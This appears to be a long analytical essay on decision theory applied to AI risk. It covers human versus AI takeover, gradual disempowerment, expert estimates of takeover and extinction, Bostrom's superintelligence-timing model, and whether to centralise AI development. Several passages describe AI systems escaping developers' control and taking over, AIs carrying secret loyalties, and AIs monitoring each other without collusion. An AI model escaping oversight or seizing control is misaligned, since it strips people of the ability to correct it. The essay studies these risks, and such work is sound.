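In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares the future if a human used AI to take over the world with the future if AI systems took over for themselves. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them more closely than society monitors people. He finds current models kinder and more patient than most humans.

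But neither an average human nor an average AI would take over the world. An AI that did so would have escaped its developers' control, which suggests that their training had failed. Davidson replies that training has two aims, to make the AI accept human control and to give it good values. A takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI accept control, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values. A human who took over would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. He adds that an AI able to take over would have to be extremely competent, so it would be less likely than a human to make disastrous mistakes.

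Davidson himself raises several objections. We know much less about future AIs' values than about humans', so the AIs that take over could be much worse than average. Developers are likely to train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward success more than kindness. Such systems might waste most of the future on things nobody values. A human ruler would probably care about love, friendship and play, would have less reason to be cruel once secure, and could ask AI advisers to help him avoid mistakes.

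His comparison is weakest where it relies on the good behaviour of today's models. People can still correct or replace those models, so how they behave now is limited evidence of what much more powerful systems would do if no one could check them. His point about cruelty is stronger, since history has many cruel rulers and developers have no reason to train an AI to enjoy suffering.

The choice of decision theory could also reverse the comparison. Suppose a human takeover has a 90% chance of a lock-in worth 0.3 and a 10% chance of one worth −1, while an AI takeover is certain to waste most of the future, leaving a value of 0.1. Under EU the human takeover is better, at 0.17 compared with 0.10. At k = 2 the AI takeover is better, at 0.10 compared with 0.05, because the risk-averse chooser gives extra weight to the chance of a cruel ruler. The ranking changes at about k = 1.6. At Buchak's limit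 of reasonable caution, the human takeover is slightly worse than extinction.

### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without anyone seizing it, through what researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably satisfied. If AI did those jobs better and more cheaply, each organisation could sensibly replace people one role at a time, and the public would have less to bargain with. Laws might still give people votes and property, but AI systems would make most of the decisions, and people might be unable to reverse the change without wrecking the economy.

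In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill says that in most scenarios in which humans lose power, people in general feel fairly happy about it. Such a lock-in would probably be mediocre rather than oppressive, at least at first. It could also be unusually hard to escape because, unlike a coup, a gradual loss of influence gives people no clear moment to resist and no regime to oppose. Later generations would depend entirely on systems that could run without them, so we can infer little about ℓ from a comfortable beginning.

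### What the probability estimates measure

The best-known recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models from human feedback. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

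At a lecture in Toronto the previous week, Christiano called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. A gradual loss of control could meet this definition, since it doesn't require a violent seizure or extinction.

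Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* notes that he is concerned about future systems that can improve themselves and calls the risk from existing models "low".

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Next three years | About 50% |
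| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| MacAskill | An event stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars | By 2100 | Below 1% |
| MacAskill | An event meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation | By 2100 | Above 50% |
| *Beyond Existential Risk* | Lock-in of any kind, good or bad | This century | At least as high as extinction |
| No good estimate | Permanent human tyranny | – | – |

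MacAskill's figure of under 1% measures a different event from Hubinger's, so the two don't necessarily conflict. An AI that killed everyone could still spread to the stars, and so could another species that evolved after a pandemic had wiped out humanity. MacAskill's figure therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of human extinction.

The chance of an AI takeover isn't the same as the chance of extinction either. MacAskill thinks that if humans lose power, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is above 50% and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping all of present civilisation going would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it could be enough for a few of the AIs to care slightly about people. Combining his 80% with Christiano's 50% chance of takeover would give a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of survival under AI rule, so most of the takeover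 risk would be a risk of lock-in.

Others are less optimistic. One reader of Hutchinson's essay replied to MacAskill that there are compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction. Christiano thinks many people could die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if nobody kept the environment habitable. The second danger is a problem for MacAskill's argument, because AIs that didn't want to kill anyone could still make the planet unliveable while pursuing other goals. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes the middle position that a takeover would kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not everyone.

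The evidence on permanent human tyranny is much poorer. At a summit on existential risk in February 2026, MacAskill asked 16 people where a capable person should work, and they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, ahead of misaligned AI. But the answer to that question depends on how neglected and solvable each problem is, as well as how likely and bad it is. MacAskill warns that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

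MacAskill also expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured by variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowerment. We can't work out a probability of tyranny from this estimate, because it combines the probability of lock-in with the size of its effects and includes good lock-ins as well as bad ones.

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with results, but nobody can check whether a regime has lasted forever. They could make testable predictions about earlier steps, such as whether one country will control most of the world's AI computing power by 2035. Even if they predicted that correctly, they still wouldn't know whether the control would last or how the country would use it.

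The estimates for AI takeover and extinction are personal judgements by people who have chosen to work on these dangers. They also mostly describe the risk on the world's present course, whereas q in the extinction gamble is the risk if humanity refuses a particular lock-in. The same person could give a very different figure for q.

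## What do these theories imply about how fast to build advanced AI?

The risk q in an extinction gamble depends partly on when humanity takes the gamble. Waiting may give researchers time to make advanced AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime, and the world may become more dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this trade-off and finds that an early launch is often worth a high risk of extinction.

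He adopts a "person-affecting" standpoint, which counts only the interests of people already alive. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die during the operation, but she will die soon if she refuses it. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day.

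In the simplest version of the model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. If they never launch it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If they launch it and it goes well, Bostrom assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has probability q, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when (1 − q) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when q is below 97%. If success brought only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

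The 97% is the same EU limit as before, 1 − ℓ. If extinction is worth 0 and 1,400 years of life is worth 1, ordinary human life without superintelligence is worth 40/1,400, or about 0.03. The acceptable risk is this high because the model assigns ordinary life the value that earlier examples assigned to a nearly worthless lock-in.

### What risk aversion does to the 97%

We can apply REU to Bostrom's numbers as an illustration, though he does not use it himself. If we treat the two life expectancies as fixed outcomes, a risk-averse person compares 40 years for certain with a 1 − q chance of 1,400. She favours launching when (1 − q)^k is greater than 40/1,400.

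| If the launch succeeds | k = 1 (EU) | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 83% | 69% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 25% | 18% |
| 60 years | 33% | 18% | 13% |

Each figure is the highest acceptable risk of universal death. Real lifespans vary, but if the yearly risk of death is constant in each world, applying the power function to the whole range of lifespans divides both life expectancies by k. The undiscounted limits therefore stay the same.

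At the most caution Buchak considers reasonable, the first limit is still about 75%. So someone who values 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years needs more than ordinary risk aversion to refuse a risk that most people would find outrageous. Discounting may explain the refusal better. In the second row, a discount rate of 3% a year makes most of the extra centuries too distant to count for much, and the EU limit falls by more than half.

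Bostrom allows for caution by curving the utility function so that an extra decade matters less in a life that is already long. At his main setting, 0.26, a life of n years has a utility proportional to n^0.74. This lowers the limit in the first row from 97% to about 93%. In a simple choice like this one, that setting is equivalent to REU with a k of about 1.35, and his highest setting, 0.35, is equivalent to a k of about 1.5. He concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture", but he doesn't test any caution beyond what Pettigrew calls moderate.

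### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than another year of ordinary mortality would cost. In symbols, this is when the risk has fallen to

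(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch should happen once it is down to about 19%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

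Faster safety progress does not always justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has tables for a version with a 3% discount rate, in which life after the launch is twice as good as life now. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in this version is 6.7 years, or 8.4 years with the curved utility function.

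Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study and can use its abilities in their work. In one scenario, safety work on a finished system reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and more than six years if it starts at 80%. A 1.3-year pause would cut the risk nearly in half. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and pausing before deploying it.

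This scenario may be the relevant one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. But the rapid early progress is an assumption, and a system able to hide its faults could prevent it. Bostrom also says that any lead a developer has now is only a few months, so no company could pause for 1.3 years alone and stay ahead.

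A further version adds safety tests. The chooser doesn't know the starting risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and runs a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so the tests identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk from 23% to 21%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly, because good results make it unnecessary to wait longer. Testing raises expected utility in both cases, though someone who follows REU might refuse such a weak test because they fear a misleading pass.

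### Many separate deaths or one shared catastrophe

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or roughly 7.5% of those now alive. Bostrom's model treats losing this share of humanity one by one the same as a 7.5% risk that everyone dies together. According to a footnote, we can read his probability of doom as the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill.

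Each danger gives an individual a 7.5% chance of dying, so someone who applies REU to her own lifespan gives both the same extra weight. For humanity as a whole, the separate deaths add up to a nearly certain loss of 7.5% of the population, while the shared risk is a 7.5% chance of losing everyone. If we apply REU to the total and count each life equally, someone with k = 2 would accept a shared risk of at most 3.8% to avoid the nearly certain loss.

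The table recalculates Bostrom's best delays both ways, as another illustration. The risk falls by 10% a year, and there is no discounting.

| | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| REU on each person's own lifespan, k = 2 | 9 months | 9.4 years |
| REU on humanity's total years of life, k = 2 | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| REU on humanity's total years of life, k = 3 | 9.8 years | 18.5 years |

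Risk aversion about one's own life hardly changes when to launch advanced AI, because waiting and launching both risk death. But risk aversion about the total across everyone can favor waiting years longer, because it gives extra weight to a shared catastrophe and no extra weight to deaths that are certain to happen.

Mogensen and Pettigrew disagreed over this same choice of method, whether to start from each person's prospects or from total welfare. Bostrom's standpoint fits the first method better, since it concerns what is good for each person now alive. But many people think the end of humanity would be worse than the same number of separate deaths. This gives them a reason to wait that his model leaves out, whatever their attitude to risk.

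### Who would rather wait

The best delay also differs from person to person. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's formula, the best delay is then about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years and almost thirteen years for someone who expects another sixty. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

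Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view that seventy years or so is a full life, which would give more weight to the young and lengthen the delay. In his view, a life of that length might seem complete only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He thinks people's concern for their families makes little difference, since grandparents' wish for their grandchildren to be safe is roughly offset by grandchildren's wish for their grandparents to live.

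But old and young people disagree here even if they have the same attitude to risk and accept the same probabilities. A government that knew everyone's k would still have to decide how many years of a young person's life it may risk to save an old person.

### Future generations

Counting future people changes the best time to build advanced AI much more than risk aversion does. If a flourishing civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses about a hundred-millionth of its value. Someone who maximises expected utility should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from this impersonal standpoint.

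The main downside of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose this background risk is 0.2% a year, the risk from launching starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year. Humanity is most likely to survive if it waits more than 22 years, compared with the best delay of eight months in the person-affecting model. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best delay for survival is about eight years.

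These delays are the same for every k, because the option with the higher chance of survival stochastically dominates when the only possible outcomes are extinction and flourishing. The case for a long delay therefore requires only the view that future lives matter, not risk aversion.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the narrower standpoint, complaining that it lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy as merely the result of a calculation for existing people. He adds that even existing people care about more than their own well-being, and that most would be baffled by the suggestion that a 20% or even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse is worth taking for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should take such a step without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not discuss.

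Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the comments on the paper's online version, saying that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the mathematics but a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which he calls the appropriate one without limiting it to existing people. Unlike human extinction, a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future people from existing.

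Häggström's demand for consent also has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. While the majority decides, people who would gladly have taken the risk will die. But they would have died without superintelligence anyway, whereas a launch imposes a new danger on people who object to it. That difference supports asking for consent before launching, but it doesn't settle how people should vote.

### The missing lock-in

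In Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence leads either to everyone's death or to long, healthy lives. He notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which would raise the highest tolerable chance of misalignment, perhaps to 100%. But the limit rises only if the survivors' lives are worth living. One commenter on the paper objected that the powerful might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, which could be worse than death.

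Suppose a failed launch brings 1,400 years of servitude, as bad as the years after a successful launch are good. Under expected utility, the highest acceptable chance of failure drops from 97% to 49%. At k = 2, it drops from 83% to 28%.

A permanent ban on superintelligence might also count as a lock-in. From the person-affecting standpoint, its value is the 0.03 assigned to ordinary life. From the impersonal standpoint, its value depends on how good a civilisation without superintelligence could become, and for how long. Someone who thinks this value could reach 0.9 should accept at most a 10% risk of extinction to avoid the ban under EU, or 5% at k = 2. So the argument for a long delay based on concern for future people does not automatically support a permanent one.

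### Can faster growth be safer?

Economists have studied a related question about technology in general. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner will tolerate far more risk if the AI also makes people live longer, because rich people gain little from more goods but a great deal from more years of life. This is also why Bostrom's limits are so high.

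Jones assumes that stopping is safe, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that the world is already dangerous and that the yearly risk depends on the level of technology. Total risk then depends on how long humanity spends at each dangerous level. A hundred years at a 0.2% yearly risk gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Developing twice as fast shortens this period to fifty years and lowers the chance to just under 10%. If the danger never ends, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So in this model, faster development can lower the total risk but never raise it.

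They give two reasons to hope that the danger will end. New technologies such as vaccines can provide protection, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk could then rise at first and fall later. Speed can bring long-term safety only if the risk follows this pattern, and they acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted the pattern without defending it.

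For AI, the larger problem is that the result holds only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures advance at their old pace, and the probability of survival falls to zero. AI developers who speed up capabilities but not alignment research are closer to this example than to the case where everything speeds up together.

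Some risks also come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. In Jones's earlier "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries its own chance of disaster, so developing it sooner changes the date of the danger but not its size, and only stopping avoids it. A newer version of the paper, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, adds that faster growth makes such risks worse if running more experiments at once raises the danger more than proportionally, which could happen if hurried companies skip safety checks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

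REU would change none of these rankings, because the growth models treat every catastrophe as equally bad. They include permanent losses of welfare that are as complete as extinction, but not a lock-in worth 0.5 or −1.

### When waiting is itself a gamble

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes with less oversight. If computing hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. Governments could also fail to end the pause. A pause strict enough to work worldwide might need a powerful enforcement apparatus.

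Whether risk aversion then favours waiting depends on which path has the worst outcome. Suppose launching now has a 40% risk of extinction and otherwise leads to flourishing. The other rows describe three possible delays.

| | Extinction | Lock-in | Flourishing | EU | REU (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Delay with a risk of war | 35% | 0% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
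| Delay with a risk of a lock-in worth 0.35 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Delay with a risk of a lock-in worth −1 | 8% | 15% | 77% | 0.62 | 0.32 |

In the second row, some of the extinction risk comes from a war during the delay. Delaying still lowers the total extinction risk, so it ranks above launching for every k. In the third row, delaying replaces much of the extinction risk with a chance of mediocre lock-in. An EU follower narrowly prefers to launch, but the risk-averse chooser waits because the lock-in is better than extinction.

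The last row reverses this. Waiting gives a better chance of flourishing and a much lower risk of extinction, and an EU follower would wait. The risk-averse chooser launches because waiting could end in a tyranny worse than extinction. If a hurried launch were more likely to lead to such a tyranny, she would wait. Someone who fears a terrible lock-in therefore has to judge which path makes it more likely before choosing how fast to build.

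Aversion to ambiguity can favour speed when the benefits of waiting are uncertain. Suppose a launch now has a known 50% risk, but safety work might reduce it by anything from zero to 10% a year. In Bostrom's timing model without discounting, someone who is sure of the 10% waits 9.4 years. A follower of maximin expected utility judges every delay by its worst case, in which the work achieves nothing and people die while they wait, so she launches immediately. This example treats the risk of launching as known, but people who call for precaution usually think it is at least as uncertain as the benefits of waiting.

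For someone who cares about the difference she makes, the answer depends on what is already happening. In the first model, with k = 2, she would start a launch if the risk of extinction was below 83%, but would stop one already under way only if the risk was above 98.6%. Two people who agree about every probability could therefore disagree about whether to pause, because one regards the race to superintelligence as the default and the other as an action.

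### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to a passage of the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the reasons were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that include alignment.

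The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

The postponement adds only three days of waiting, so it has little effect but also does little harm. In Bostrom's model, those three days expose the average person to a risk of death of about one in 5,000. The postponement is worthwhile if the extra work on security and alignment lowers the risk of universal death by more than 0.02 percentage points. Three more days of ordinary safety progress would barely achieve this, so most of the benefit would have to come from what the staff do differently during the six weeks.

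Bostrom's advice also suggests that a later pause would achieve more. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, six weeks of it removes about 1%. Bostrom assumes a rate of 70% a year for the first months after a finished system exists, so six weeks of work then would remove about 13%.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up as AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. He expects the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for the whole industry to delay it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days and the 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

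Neither is close to the delays of several years that Bostrom's basic timing model gives for a starting risk of 50%, let alone the decades that concern for future people could justify. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

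Amodei regards stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether the race is a good reason to hurry depends on how much worse the rival would be. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise finish first with a 20% risk of extinction, the delay would lower this to 19%, and a rival's system would carry a 30% risk. The delay lowers the total risk unless it raises the rival's chance of finishing first by more than about nine percentage points. If extinction is the only danger, this threshold is the same at every k. A risk-averse company has more reason to hurry if the rival is more likely to impose a terrible lock-in, and less if the rival's lock-in would be mild.

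If every company joined a delay, none would fall behind the others. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had sent a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Such a mechanism could make longer delays possible, but someone would have to control it.

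## Is it worth concentrating control over AI to lower the risk of extinction?

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes an authoritarian world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours this government, but expected utility theory rejects it.

The paper explains the disagreement by splitting an action's effect into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value the future would otherwise have had. The trajectory impact is the change in the value of a future without catastrophe, multiplied by the probability of getting one. Forming the government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of (0.95 − 1) × 1 = −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Someone who follows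 maxipok considers only the existential impact. This does little harm if all futures without a catastrophe are about equally good, but concentrating control over AI could easily have both kinds of impact.

Risk aversion can justify the bargain only if it is extreme. Under REU, refusing the government is worth 0.99^k, which falls below 0.95 when k exceeds about 5.1. That value of k is roughly twice Buchak's limit, and a birdwatcher with that much risk aversion would give up a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species to be certain of seeing three.

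Even then, the result depends on the loss being certain. Suppose the government instead had a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny with a utility of 0, and otherwise did no harm. Its expected utility would still be 0.95, but no degree of risk aversion would favour it, because it would raise the chance of ending up at 0 from 1% to 5%. An extremely cautious person could accept a certain, mild loss of freedom in return for safety, but not this risk of tyranny.

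### How control over AI could become control over everyone

A ruler who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to the press. AI systems could do the same jobs without those risks. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, gives the example of AI tax officials that would never leak or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents. Legislatures and courts have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to stop a government that acts as fast as its AI systems allow.

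Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that centralising AI development would make such a coup easier. A single project would have no competitors to keep up with, so it could keep its best systems to itself instead of selling them. Its leaders could give an AI a secret loyalty, a hidden aim of serving one person or group, and few outsiders would have the expertise to discover it. The project would also probably have closer ties to the government than any one of several competing projects would.

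Power could become just as concentrated without a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI decides whose instructions the system follows. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone from catching up. Its governing board would in effect be a world government. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. But if one did, its chief executive or largest shareholders could rule the world.

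### An enforced halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants countries to stop racing to build superintelligence. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. Governments would then use it to halt frontier development until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence built soon to escape human control and probably cause extinction, and they think a halt would prevent this.

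They rate this plan and three alternatives on four risks:

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the last row, countries keep AI at a safe level by threatening to sabotage any rival project that goes too far.

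The halt is rated at least as well as every alternative on every risk. If the ratings are right, people should prefer it whatever their attitude to risk, unless the drawbacks of delay are too great. But the ratings come from people who favour a halt, and they apply to one that governments manage to coordinate.

Even so, Barnett and Scher put the risk of a bad lock-in no lower under a halt than under light regulation. The enforcement described in MIRI's *Summary* of the plan helps explain why. It could include monitoring advanced chips, restricting the publication of better algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work. An authority with these powers worldwide could also use them to silence critics. MIRI concedes in a footnote that any safe path probably requires giving fewer parties control over AI. It considers the risk of authoritarian lock-in relatively low if countries build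 the off switch together, and more severe if one country wins a decisive advantage and then imposes the halt.

Bostrom also thinks the danger depends on who pauses development. If the leading company pauses alone, nobody has to enforce the pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. If a government imposes the pause but exempts military programmes, a coup could become easier. An international ban with effective inspections might close that loophole, but the inspectors' powers could push the world towards totalitarianism, and development could not continue in any country.

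### One project or several

A single national project could lower the risk of extinction by gaining a long lead. If the US combined its companies' computing power, it might get far enough ahead of China to pause when its systems became dangerous. The project could also use the government's best security to keep terrorists and rival states from stealing its models.

Forethought doubts that the lead would materialise. China might centralise its own development or try harder to steal American models, and a project founded to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow down. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

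This conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledges that a higher risk of AI takeover could outweigh its worry about concentrated power. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome, yet they also reject a national project, because it would still be racing to build superintelligence. A high risk of extinction is therefore a reason to centralise only if the central project would be more careful.

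An international project would try to gain the same lead while dividing control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and would use their lead to slow down at crucial points. Each government would have a reason to stop the others from taking over. The members are all democracies, partly because people elsewhere may be more willing to accept a dictator. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

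The project's monopoly would also be its main weakness, because no rival developer would be left to resist if one member took control. Bureaucracy could make the project fall behind countries that refused to join, or make it less competent at preventing an AI takeover. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the proposal, the author has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

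*It's 2030 and we fucked up* argues for keeping several competing developers and giving the public access to strong models. Competitors have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and wide access helps people defend themselves. For example, a hospital that can't afford a security team could use AI to watch its network day and night. The essay is also fairly optimistic about loss of control. It argues that when current models fail, they usually do the assigned task badly or take a shortcut rather than secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another without much fear that they will collude. The essay acknowledges that this could change as models become more capable.

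The argument for wide access is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but takes no clear position on bioweapons. MIRI thinks AI will make bioweapons easier to produce than to defend against. If MIRI is right, we are close to the world-government case, in which a small group can kill everyone. Careful developers would then not be enough, because a single attacker with a strong enough model could cause extinction.

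Competition also pushes companies to neglect safety, and it might not prevent lock-in. One company could pull far ahead of the rest, or AI could make most people's work worthless and leave the owners of AI with most of the wealth and political power. The essay argues that the second outcome could not last while democracy survives, because voters in both major US parties would demand a remedy. But voters may not be able to get one if AI weakens democracy first.

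### When a cautious person should centralise

An invented example shows how these dangers trade off between fast development by several competitors and a single controlled project. In this example, mild lock-in is worth 0.5.

| | Flourishing | Mild lock-in | Extinction | Tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | 60% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Single project | 48% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

The single project cuts the extinction risk by two thirds, but it more than doubles the risk of tyranny and makes flourishing less likely. Whether this is worth it depends on how bad the tyranny would be.

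| Value of tyranny | Theory | Competing developers | Single project | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | EU | 0.653 | 0.646 | Competing developers |
| 0.05 | REU (k = 2) | 0.429 | 0.446 | Single project |
| −0.5 | EU | 0.625 | 0.580 | Competing developers |
| −0.5 | REU (k = 2) | 0.376 | 0.322 | Competing developers |

If tyranny is worth 0.05, extinction is the worst outcome. The single project's REU is 0.92² × 0.05 + 0.8² × 0.45 + 0.48² × 0.5 = 0.446, and the risk-averse chooser prefers it because it lowers the probability of extinction by 17 percentage points. If tyranny is worth −0.5, tyranny is the worst outcome, and the same chooser wants to avoid the single project because it makes tyranny more likely. Her probabilities and attitude to risk are the same in both cases, so risk aversion alone doesn't determine whether she should centralise.

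EU ranks competing developers above the single project if tyranny is worth less than about 0.14, and REU with k = 2 does so if it is worth less than about −0.08. The two rankings differ only when tyranny is roughly as bad as extinction, so someone who thinks tyranny would be much worse than extinction can favour competing developers without choosing between the two theories. Maxipok ranks the single project higher in both versions, because it gives an 80% chance of avoiding both extinction and tyranny, compared with 70% for competing developers.

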